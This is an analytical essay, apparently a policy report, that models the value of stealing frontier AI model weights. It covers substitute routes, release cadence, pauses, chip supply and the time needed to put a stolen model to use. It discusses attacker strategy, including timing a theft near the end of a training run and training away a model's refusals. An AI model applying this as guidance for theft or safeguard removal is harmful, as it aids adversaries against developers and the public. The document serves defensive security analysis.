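### When the other routes are uncertain

So far M has been a fixed date, but a thief doesn't know in advance when its research will succeed or when someone will publish a good enough open model. Commey's model allows for this by having substitutes arrive at random dates. If the routes are independent, their yearly rates of success add. A total rate of 2 a year means an average wait of half a year.

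His formula for the adversary's expected access is λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)]. If the substitute arrives at date T, access from then on is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years. The average of e^(−ρT) over all possible dates is λ/(λ + ρ), and dividing this by ρ gives the formula.

This example compares a thief whose other routes are fast with one whose other routes are slow. Both cases use an assumed theft rate of 1 a year and the discount rate from Commey's baseline, 0.35 a year.

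| | Other routes at 2 a year | Other routes at 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait if theft is possible | 4 months | 8 months |
| Average wait if the developer stops theft | 6 months | 24 months |
| Discounted access the thief loses | 5 per cent | 27 per cent |

Stopping theft delays the thief by an average of two months if the alternatives are fast and sixteen if they are slow. With fast alternatives, theft would have come first only one time in three. In those cases the thief has to wait another six months on average, so the overall average delay is a third of six months, or two. With slow alternatives, theft would have come first two times in three and the further wait averages 24 months, so the overall average delay is sixteen.

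The same reasoning applies to a temporary delay. Suppose the developer can rule out theft for six months, after which the risk returns to 1 a year. With fast alternatives, this delays the thief by about 1.3 months on average, or 63 per cent of the delay from preventing theft permanently. With slow alternatives, the average delay is about 3.5 months, or 22 per cent of the delay from permanent prevention. Each percentage equals the chance that another route succeeds within the six months.

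Each extra month of protection is worth a little less than the one before, and its value falls faster when the thief's alternatives are good. There is no sharp cap like the one a fixed M creates.

A thief that can't steal may also try harder to find a substitute. Commey models this by letting each actor choose how much effort to put into the search. In his formula, extra speed is worth more to an actor whose total rate is lower. After the developer stops theft, a small increase in speed becomes about twice as valuable to the thief with fast alternatives and nearly five times as valuable to the one with slow alternatives. Both would have reason to spend more on research or distillation, so the gains of two and sixteen months are probably too high.

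Commey uses the model to rank four ways of releasing an AI model: controlled access, an early copy for selected defenders before publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. He tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Controlled access came out best in 25.3 per cent of combinations in the quarter of the range where adversaries find substitutes most slowly, compared with 12.9 per cent in the quarter where they find them fastest. This is a softer version of the cap, because withholding a model achieves less when adversaries can soon get something equivalent.

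The overall ranking depends heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. Controlled access was best in 18.3 per cent of combinations with his main ranges, 7.7 per cent with narrower ones and 32.3 per cent with wider ones. He warns that the percentages are not probabilities, and his input values are illustrations rather than estimates.

Two of his simplifications matter especially for theft. He assumes that access is all or nothing, so an adversary that already has an adequate substitute gains nothing from stealing a better model. He also assumes that the routes are independent, which rules out events that affect several at once. For example, a developer that discovered an intruder might tighten both its internal security and its checks on customers, slowing both theft and distillation.

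Commey distinguishes the lag between releases from the time a particular actor needs to find a substitute, and says that nobody has measured the second. So a published lag also shouldn't be turned directly into one of his rates. For example, an average lag of four months between releases doesn't mean that a particular thief finds a substitute at a rate of 3 a year.

### The head start in trade-secret law

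American courts face a similar problem when a company steals a trade secret that it could eventually have worked out itself. Under the head-start rule, they limit the remedy to the time the theft saved. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most states' trade secret laws, allows damages for the period while the information remains a protected secret, plus any further period while the thief keeps an advantage over honest competitors.

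A well-known example is *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1965. Former employees of Minnesota Mining (now 3M) had used its confidential information to develop a competing precision tape recorder. The court upheld a two-year ban on using the secrets, because an honest competitor would have needed roughly that long to build a successful machine after the secrets became public. A permanent ban would have done more than remove the former employees' head start, and no ban would have let them keep it. The trial court awarded no damages, but the same reasoning limits damages in other cases.

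The two years in *Winston* correspond to the own lag M. In the standard example, the rule would make the thief pay for its advantage from March to June, when it was using a model it could not yet have matched. It would owe nothing for July onward, because by then it would have had the capability anyway.

However, M may be longer for legal purposes than for security. A court asks how long honest development would have taken, whereas a developer deciding how much to spend on protection has to count every route the thief would really use, lawful or not. Distillation through fake accounts may not count as honest development, although Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes the question of whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets as novel. If a court excluded distillation and accepted the estimate of 13 months, a thief whose copy worked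 after two months would have a head start of 11 months. For the developer, which has to include distillation, the same theft brings the capability forward by only four and a half months.

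## How far apart generations come and how large each step is

The standard example assumes that the developer finishes a new generation every three months and that each one adds 3.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI and Anthropic have released enough models since August 2025 to test both assumptions.

### The release record

| Developer | Model | Release date | Days since the one before | ECI | Step |
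|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | | 150.0 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 | 153.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 | 156.5 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158.7 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | 161.1 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | | 150.0 | |
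| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 155.0 | 5.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | 155.9 | 0.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 157.7 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | 162.5 | 4.8 |

The scores come from Epoch AI, which used data from 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra came an average of 78 days (about 2.6 months) apart, with gaps of 49 to 126 days. The four steps with scores averaged 2.8 points. OpenAI's steps were a little smaller and more frequent than those in the standard example, and its rate of progress was about 1.0 points a month instead of 1.2.

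These averages depend on which models count as generations. The table leaves out GPT-5.1, which scored slightly below GPT-5, and GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model that came a month before GPT-5.4 and scored almost the same. Including both shortens the average wait to 56 days. The table also leaves out OpenAI's Pro versions. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5, but the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored about two to three points higher than the standard ones.

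Anthropic's steps are less even. Opus 4.6 added five points and Opus 4.7 less than one. Fable 5 came only twelve days after Opus 4.8 and added almost five. A thief who copied Opus 4.8 on its release day and took a month to get it working would have started 4.8 points behind Anthropic's best model.

Both companies have released new models since October. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). That was five months after Fable 5, and Fable 5.1 came out in between. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Rojas reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). That was 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's average interval stays at 78 days.

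Some of the latest progress is in cost, which the ECI doesn't measure. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-stage professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI cut its prices at the same time, so only part of that saving would carry over to a thief's own machines. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also says the new models need fewer output tokens, so a thief short of chips could get more work out of one than its ECI score suggests.

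The size of each step is uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent range for GPT-5.5 runs from 156.4 to 161.5, which includes the scores of both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch also revises its scores. In June, ProPakistani reported 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and by September these had become 162.5 and 161.7. The average rate is more certain, because Epoch fits it to all thirteen reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. Extended to 1 January 2027, the trend reaches about 170, but Epoch's 90 per cent range for a record-setting model on that date runs from 166 to 176, a width of nearly three standard steps.

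For a thief who can break into several developers, the frontier advances in smaller, more frequent steps than for one who can reach only OpenAI. Between GPT-5 and Fable 5, the record across all developers rose seven times in 306 days, or about once every six weeks, by an average of 1.8 points each time.

Rerunning the theft in the standard example with OpenAI's real dates and scores shows how much these differences matter. The thief's copy of each model works two months after release. Without stealing, the thief would have matched the model six months after release.

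| Model the thief copies | Worth of the theft (point-months) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 |

By stealing GPT-5.4, the thief gains 6.5 points for the 37 days when it would otherwise still have had the equivalent of GPT-5, and 3.2 points for the 86 days when it would have had the equivalent of GPT-5.2. The four thefts average about 15 point-months, compared with 18 in the standard example. The example's round numbers therefore slightly overstate the thief's gain, but this error is small compared with the uncertainty about the thief's own lag.

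### If the thief takes every generation

Suppose the thief copies every generation, always with the same lag L. Each generation puts the developer ahead by Δ points, and it takes the thief L months to make up that step. Each generation therefore adds Δ × L point-months to the developer's lead. Since a new generation arrives every T months, the lead averages

average gap = Δ × L / T = g × L

where g is the rate of progress. In the standard example, the developer leads by 3.6 points for two months, the thief is level for one month, and then the next generation arrives. That makes 7.2 point-months every three months, or 2.4 points on average. If the lag is three months, the developer leads by 3.6 points all the time. If it is four, the developer leads by 7.2 points for one month in three and by 3.6 for the other two, which averages 4.8. Each extra month of lag adds 1.2 points to the average,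 until L reaches M and the thief would do just as well without stealing.

For a given lag, the average gap depends only on the ratio of the steps' size to their spacing. With a two-month lag, a developer that added 7.2 points every six months would lead by 7.2 points for two months and by nothing for four, so the average would again be 2.4. Even if the steps are unequal or irregular, the average gap over a long period is the average number of points gained per month times the lag. At OpenAI's actual rate of 1.0 points a month, a thief who always trailed by two months would be about 2.0 points behind on average.

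The formula assumes that the thief steals every generation, so the delay applies to each one and every extra month of delay is worth the same. When the thief steals only once, each extra month tends to be worth less than the last, because the copy is going out of date. A thief who misses some generations will fall further behind.

A month of delay is worth more when the field is moving faster. Epoch finds that the best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14. Each extra month of lag added half a point to the average gap at the old pace and adds nearly 1.2 points at the new one.

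The average does not show how often the thief matches the developer. With a lag of two months, the thief matches the developer a third of the time if generations come every three months, and two thirds of the time if they come every six. If the developer added 1.2 points every month, the thief would never catch up. Small, frequent steps are therefore safer for someone who worries mainly about the months in which the thief has the best model in the world.

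### If the thief steals only once

The spacing of generations matters much more when a thief steals one model and chooses it well. If progress is smooth, the thief's gain starts at g × (M − L) points on the day the copy works and shrinks steadily to zero on the day the thief would have matched the stolen model anyway. The total gain is the area of a triangle, ½ × g × (M − L)², which is ½ × 1.2 × 16 = 9.6 point-months with the standard lags. If progress comes in steps at the same average rate, the total gain is larger. The table shows what a theft is worth in that case if the thief copies a new generation one month after it exists.

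| | Smooth progress | 3.6 points every 3 months | 7.2 points every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of the theft (point-months) | 9.6 | 18 | 28.8 |
| Removed by the first extra month of delay | 4.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Removed by the second | 3.0 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Removed by the third | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Removed by the fourth | 0.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

If models improve in six-month steps, the thief gains a full 7.2-point step and keeps that advantage for four months, because it gets nothing new by other routes until 1 July. Each of the four months of extra delay is then equally valuable. If progress is smooth, nearly half the benefit comes from the first month of delay.

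The advantage comes entirely from timing. Suppose the thief instead copies whatever model is newest on a random day and takes a month to get it working. The model could be new or nearly obsolete, but on average this theft is worth ½ × 1.2 × 5² = 15 point-months, whether progress is smooth or comes in steps of any size.

A thief can therefore gain a lot by waiting. Suppose an intruder is inside the developer's network on 1 March and expects to be thrown out as soon as it copies anything. Stealing the January model that day is worth 10.8 point-months to the intruder. Waiting until 1 April and copying the next generation on the day it exists is worth 25.2. Waiting is better if the chance of staying hidden for another month is more than about 43 per cent. An intruder who has taken nothing may be waiting for the next model, so a developer should probably be most watchful around the end of a training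 run.

### Points, hours and thresholds

All of these figures depend on the ECI, and another scale can give different results. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If the horizon doubles every four months, a six-month lag is one and a half doublings, so the leader's horizon is about 2.8 times (2^1.5) the follower's. With a two-month lag, it is about 1.4 times the follower's.

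When the leader can do ten-hour tasks, a follower six months behind can do tasks of about three and a half hours. A year later, the leader can do 80-hour tasks and the follower 28-hour ones. The ratio is the same, but the difference has grown from about 6.5 hours to 52. The same theft is therefore eight times as valuable in the second year if its value is measured in hours, but equally valuable in both years if measured in doublings. Measuring in hours is equivalent to counting doublings and multiplying by a stakes weight that doubles every four months.

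Epoch AI compared the ECI with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the horizon doubles at a steady rate. It found that progress sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024 on the ECI, but by 40 per cent in October 2024 on METR's measure. A month of delay thus became 1.9 times as valuable by the ECI and 1.4 times as valuable by METR's measure.

The measured size of a single step can depend even more on the scale used. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 6 points on its index. The difference was less than half a point on an earlier version of the index, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A developer using the index to decide how hard to protect Astra would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two versions.

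Equal steps on the ECI may not have equal consequences either. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. That definition doesn't ensure that the step from 158 to 162 is as useful, or as dangerous, as the step from 142 to 146.

One skill can improve unevenly as the ECI rises. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored about 75 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, the score rose by at least 65 percentage points and the ECI by 8.7 points, which is more than 7 percentage points for each ECI point. Between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the score rose by 13 percentage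 points and the ECI by 3.8 points, which is fewer than 4 for each. The second gain might still matter more, since the remaining problems are probably the hardest and a model can't score above 100 per cent.

Some steps also cross a capability threshold that earlier ones did not. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Without its production safeguards, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 per cent. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because noze reports that Astra scored only 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. But if Astra can do something that Sol could not, delaying its theft by a month is worth more to the owners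 of vulnerable networks than delaying Sol's by a month. It would make sense to value such a crossing separately and add that value to the point-months.

### The date the weights exist

The delay D starts when the weights exist, but the release record contains only public dates, and even those can be vague. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the company would start with a limited set of organisations and add paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* says selected partners had a preview of Fable 5.2 for some time before its release. At launch, Anthropic described an experiment in which the model had spent eight days building an operating system, so the weights, or a nearly final version of them, must have existed for at least eight days before 9 November, and probably for much longer.

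If a developer holds every model back for the same length of time, the public record gives the right spacing, and the only error is in D. If the holding time varies, the spacing is wrong too. For example, if the developer in the standard example held its January model back for two months and released its April model at once, the releases would be one month apart, although the developer finished the models three months apart.

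Some generations are never released. Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety problems, less than two months before it released GPT-6.2. The public saw one step in 75 days, but the company made two, an average of one every five or six weeks. An unreleased model is still worth stealing unless the developer deletes it, and a thief may not share the developer's reasons for holding it back.

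Suppose the developer in the standard example never released its April model. A thief who copied it on 1 May would have it working on 1 June and, until the July model came out, would have a model 3.6 points better than any the public could use. Nobody outside the company would have had a chance to prepare for it.

The stolen model may also differ from the public one released on the same day. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted, but Mediasat reports that both run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. When a user asks Fable for something risky in cybersecurity or biology, an older Opus model answers instead. A thief who ran the stolen weights without that rerouting would have roughly what Anthropic gives to vetted organisations.

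### When the leader stops

A stolen model goes out of date because the developer keeps making better ones and the thief's other ways of getting a model keep improving. If the developer pauses, its own progress stops and the thief's alternatives improve more slowly. Gan's model of two rival powers shows how large this effect is. The important difference is between the follower's calendar lag, which is how many months it trails now, and the time it would need to catch up once the leader has stopped.

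Let G₀ be the capability gap on the day the leader stops. The follower gains a points a month from its own research. It also closes a share δ of whatever gap remains each month through diffusion. The gap G then shrinks at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

which has the solution

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting G(t) to zero gives the catch-up time, which Gan writes as T* (it has nothing to do with the generation spacing T):

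T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

The ratio u compares what the follower gets from diffusion with what it gets from its own research on the day the leader stops. Before that day, a follower who kept pace was moving at a + δG₀ points a month, so its calendar lag was G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing one by the other gives

catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

When u is close to zero, this ratio is close to 1, and the follower's catch-up time is about equal to the calendar lag. The ratio rises with u and reaches 2 when u is about 3.9. The six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time in Gan's main scenario come from the AI Futures Project. For both to be right, about 80 per cent of the follower's progress must come from diffusion.

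In the standard example, with progress smoothed out, the gap is 7.2 points and the follower gains 1.2 points a month. Diffusion would account for 0.96 of those points and the follower's own research for 0.24. After the leader stops, the gap shrinks as follows.

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 0 |

The follower advances 3.0 points in the first three months but only 0.9 in the last three, when it has to rely mostly on its own slow research. It is still 2.2 points behind after six months, when we would expect it to have caught up if we looked only at the calendar lag.

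A longer catch-up time makes theft more attractive, because the thief skips more waiting. The next table uses the same numbers to show the value of stealing the January model if the developer changes its pace on 1 January and the stolen copy works from 1 March.

| Developer's pace from January | Months until the thief would match the January model without stealing | Worth of the theft (point-months) |
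|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points a month | 6 | 9.6 |
| 0.6 points a month | 7.3 | 12.6 |
| Stopped | 12 | 20 |

A full stop by the developer roughly doubles the value of the theft and makes delay useful for longer. Delaying the date the copy works from 1 July to 1 August saves about 2 point-months if the developer has stopped, but nothing if it keeps going. A developer that plans a pause therefore has good reason to tighten its security first.

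The size of this effect depends on how much the follower learns from the leader, which nobody has measured. If the calendar lag is four months and the catch-up time is still twelve, diffusion has to supply 94 per cent of the follower's progress. If the lag is eight months, it has to supply only 58 per cent. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch a stopped leader in six months, and the pause would add nothing to the value of a theft. Gan calls his calibration illustrative, and he takes the lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The doubling suggests the direction of the effect but isn't a forecast.

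The catch-up time also depends on when the follower starts. Gan considers an agreement under which both countries stop improving their models but keep building data centres, so the gap between their models stays the same. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times as much computing power doubles the pace of research. The pace at which the follower could do research therefore doubles with each year it waits to break the agreement. Gan finds that it would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start, 8.6 months if it did so after a year and 5.7 months after two.

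For a country that intends to cheat anyway, stealing the leader's model therefore becomes less valuable as the pause goes on. If a copy takes two months to obtain and get working, then under the simple formula above the theft is worth about 20 point-months more than secret research at the start of the pause, 12 more after one year and 6 more after two.

A country that would otherwise comply with a pause would stay 7.2 points behind until the pause ended, so it would gain 7.2 point-months from a stolen model each month. In the 36-month pause that Gan studies, a copy that worked after two months would be worth about 245 point-months, more than 25 times as much as the same theft when both sides are racing. The AI Futures Project's plan for such a pause, as Gan describes it, has inspectors count chips and confine training runs to audited data centres. A theft needs no training run, so inspectors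 could miss it unless they also checked which models the chips were running.

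## The time a thief needs to put a stolen model to use

A thief can't benefit from a stolen model until chips are running it and people have work for it to do. The standard example allows one month of absorption time (A) between copying the weights and using the model at useful scale. If absorption took three months, the theft would be worth 7.2 point-months instead of 18, and if it took five, the theft would be worth nothing.

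The one-month figure is only an assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft, so no outsider has been able to measure how long a thief takes to put a stolen model to use. The evidence has to come from what models cost to run, which chips a thief could get, and how long earlier imitators took to copy other technologies.

### Four jobs

The thief first has to reconstruct the architecture and set up software that runs the model across many chips and sends it requests. It also has to find the chips. It then has to adapt the model, for example by training away its refusals and connecting it to tools. Finally, it has to get its hackers, researchers or officials to use the model in their work.

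One team can work on the software while another looks for chips, so only the slower of the two counts. Adaptation needs a running copy and comes after both, and the staff can't build their work around the model until the engineers have adapted it. So

A = max(software, chips) + adaptation + operations.

Suppose the software and the chips take half a month each, and adaptation and operations take a quarter of a month each. If the thief works on the software and the chips at the same time, A, the total time needed to put the model to use, is one month. If the chips take two and a half months instead, A rises to three months. The software engineers then have two months to spare, so a defence that delayed them by six weeks would gain the developer no extra time.

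*CloakLM* (2026) proposes a defence that obfuscates how the weights are arranged in the memory of the chips that serve the model. A thief who copied the weights from that memory would presumably have to work out the arrangement before they could run the model. How much this delays the thief depends on how long they would be waiting for chips anyway.

A well-organised thief can do much of the work before the theft. It can test its serving software on an open model, reserve chips, and train its staff on the models it already has. A company that runs large models already has most of the software. According to Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), DeepSeek has published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. It also released two hours of data from live use, in which the average request contained about 98,000 tokens.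 This account is second-hand and concerns DeepSeek's own model, whereas a stolen American model might have an unfamiliar architecture and suit different chips. Still, a company like DeepSeek seems unlikely to need many months for this part of the job.

### What it costs to run the copy

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at RAND, says a thief would still need computing power, the architecture and some understanding of machine learning, but he calls these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. He adds that a theft might put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage.

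A thief whose own models are six months behind can gain at most six months directly from a stolen model, however fast it puts the copy to use. That is hard to reconcile with the claim of "years", which could still be right if good open models stopped appearing or if the stolen model sped up the thief's own research.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, puts a much lower value on stolen weights. He wrote after reports that bigger training runs were bringing only modest gains, while models such as OpenAI's o1 improved by using more computing on each question. Ord considers a future in which training stays at about GPT-4's scale and the computing used for inference (running the trained model) grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which he says has been falling about fourfold a year. The thief would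 still have to pay for inference, which would be "the lion's share" of the total cost at the scale on which leading companies use their models.

Nevo and Ord disagree less than it seems, because they have different amounts of use in mind. At RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens, a hacking operation that used a billion tokens would cost $5,000. The thief would have to generate about 16 trillion tokens before its running costs matched the $78 million that GPT-4 cost to train. If every task took a hundred times as many tokens, the hacking operation would cost $500,000, which a state could easily afford, but the work that had cost $78 million would cost $7.8 billion. These prices are old, but small uses would still cost far less than large ones at newer prices.

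Ord's argument also depends on where developers spend the extra computing. They can let a model think at length during training and then train a new model to give the same answers directly. DeepMind did something similar with AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program, by repeatedly training it to predict the results of its own search through possible moves. When developers do this, much of the benefit ends up in the weights, and the thief gets it with them. Developers probably spend extra computing both in training and when running the finished model. OpenAI's claim that its latest models need fewer output tokens than their predecessors is weak evidence that running costs will not keep growing.

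A thief who is short of chips could also avoid a delay by running the model with less computing per task, which would make it weaker. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold cut in inference hurts performance about as much as a fivefold cut in training. A thief with only a hundredth of the developer's computing per task would therefore get roughly the performance of a model trained with a twenty-fifth of the computing. Suppose a milder cut lowered the model's performance by 1.8 ECI points, or half a step. In the standard example, the theft would then be worth 10.8 point-months, the same as if the thief had lost a month.

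### The chips China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand to estimate that China has computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022. A separate supply-side count came to almost the same number. 80,000 Hours says the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and makes about 50 times as much.

That is a big disadvantage in competing to serve hundreds of millions of people, but China still has plenty of chips to run a stolen model. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, as in Dean's example. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 could just hold one copy, and serving it properly would take a few more. One per cent of China's stock could hold roughly a thousand copies, each answering many requests at once. This figure is rough because H100-equivalents measure only a chip's speed, and ChinaTalk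 points out that memory and software matter too. But a state could take those chips from weaker models straight away, without waiting for new ones.

The chips don't have to be in one place either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. Ord notes that inference is much easier to spread over several sites than training is, so the lack of a giant data centre should hold back a thief less than it holds back a developer.

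Much of China's supply of AI chips comes from channels that the American government is trying to close. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the country's total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

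Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. Since November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. An analyst quoted in the article estimates that overseas centres supply about 30 per cent of Chinese companies' AI computing.

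China can't quickly replace all of this at home. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that Huawei's best chip is about half as powerful as an H100. The Hindustan Times article *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that only a fifth of the advanced memory made by the Chinese company CXMT is usable.

Losing the rented chips would cut Chinese capacity by 30 per cent. If that capacity doubled every nine months, the rate Epoch AI gives for new capacity worldwide, the loss would set it back by about four and a half months. Growth seems likely to be slower, which would make the setback longer. A thief who needed almost every chip in the country would then have an absorption time of more than five months, and in the standard example would gain nothing. The loss would barely delay a thief who needed only one per cent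 of the chips.

The time needed also depends on which Chinese organisation has the file. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while the outlook for smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot is much worse. A spy agency could probably get a stolen model running sooner by giving it to one of the larger companies.

### First use and use at scale

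A thief's absorption time depends on what it wants to do with the model. A single cyber operation might need only a few copies and a small team that already knows what it wants from them. A research programme might need thousands of copies, and a national economy might need far more. The table applies assumed absorption times to the standard example.

| Purpose | Assumed absorption time | Worth of the theft (point-months) |
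|---|---|---|
| One cyber operation | Half a month | 21.6 |
| A large research programme | 3 months | 7.2 |
| Use across government and industry | 5 months or more | 0 |

The figure for the cyber operation may still be too low, because an outdated model could be good enough for the terrible misuse that Nevo worries about most.

A thief is also unlikely to reach full scale all at once. Suppose the thief in the standard example reaches a quarter of its intended scale in March, half in April, three quarters in May and full scale in June. If its monthly gain is proportional to scale, the theft is worth 9.9 point-months. It would be worth about the same if the thief could not use the model until a week into April and then used it at full scale.

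The last row is zero because a thief would face the same delays in adopting a model of its own. Those delays can be long. The economist Edwin Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that important new techniques in coal, steel, railroads and brewing generally took more than ten years to reach all the major American firms. Adoption is slower still when it requires new knowledge, new habits and coordination between organisations. But if ministries and factories need a year to adopt any new model, that year belongs in the thief's own lag M as well as in A, and the two cancel out. Only the extra time that a stolen model takes, compared with a home-grown one, reduces the value of the theft.

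A thief who has already built earlier models into their work could put a stolen one to use quickly, since replacing one model with a better one may take a few days of testing. This step probably takes longest for a thief who has never run a large model.

### The bomber that took three years to copy

The Soviet Tu-4 bomber is a good test of whether absorbing a technology can take longer than acquiring it. The Tu-4 was a copy of the American B-29, which flew its first combat raid on 5 June 1944, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). Less than eight weeks later, a B-29 in trouble landed at Vladivostok. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept it and two more that arrived later that year. The dates below come from that magazine and Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*.

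| Date | Event | Months since the first landing |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 1944 | The first B-29 lands at Vladivostok | 0 |
| 9 January 1945 | A Soviet crew flies it | 5 |
| 22 June 1945 | The programme to copy it begins | 11 |
| 28 February 1947 | The first Tu-4 leaves the factory | 31 |
| 19 May 1947 | The Tu-4 makes its first flight | 34 |
| 1948 to 1949 | The Tu-4 becomes truly operational | 41 to 65 |

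Andrei Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart and measured and photographed about 105,000 parts. More than 900 factories, research institutes and other organisations worked on the Soviet copy. Soviet plants couldn't roll aluminium to the American thickness of a sixteenth of an inch, so Tupolev varied the thickness from part to part. The engines were a Soviet design, and agents bought tyres on the war surplus market in the West. The early aircraft still had overheating engines and faulty landing gear.

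The Soviet Union took so long to absorb the B-29 that its copy, the Tu-4, lost much of its value in competition with the United States. Jets soon made the Tu-4 obsolete, and by 1954 the Soviet air force was dismantling the fleet. But a Tu-4 had dropped an atomic bomb in a test in October 1951, so an outdated bomber could still be very dangerous. Nobody knows how long the Soviet Union would have taken to build a comparable bomber without the B-29. Tupolev had begun his own long-range bomber in January 1945 and thought it could beat the B-29 on range and payload, but Stalin cancelled it when he ordered the copy.

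Software differs from bombers mainly in being easier to copy. The Soviet Union had three captured B-29s and needed factories to make more. A thief with one set of weights can make a thousand exact copies for almost nothing, so model theft has no real equivalent of the twenty months between the start of the Soviet programme and the first finished Tu-4. Chips are the closest equivalent to the factories, but a thief may already own them. A stolen model would still have a gap between first use and use at scale, as the B-29 did. Soviet pilots were flying a captured B-29 after five months, but a working fleet took at least three more years.

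### How quickly companies imitate each other

Mansfield and his colleagues studied 48 new products from American companies in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitators took about 70 per cent as long as the innovator to bring a product to market and spent about 65 per cent as much. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the products, so the figures for those 14 are the innovators' own estimates.

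In a survey of 100 American firms, Mansfield also found that rivals generally learn within 12 to 18 months that a firm has decided to develop something. They learn the details of a new product or process within about a year.

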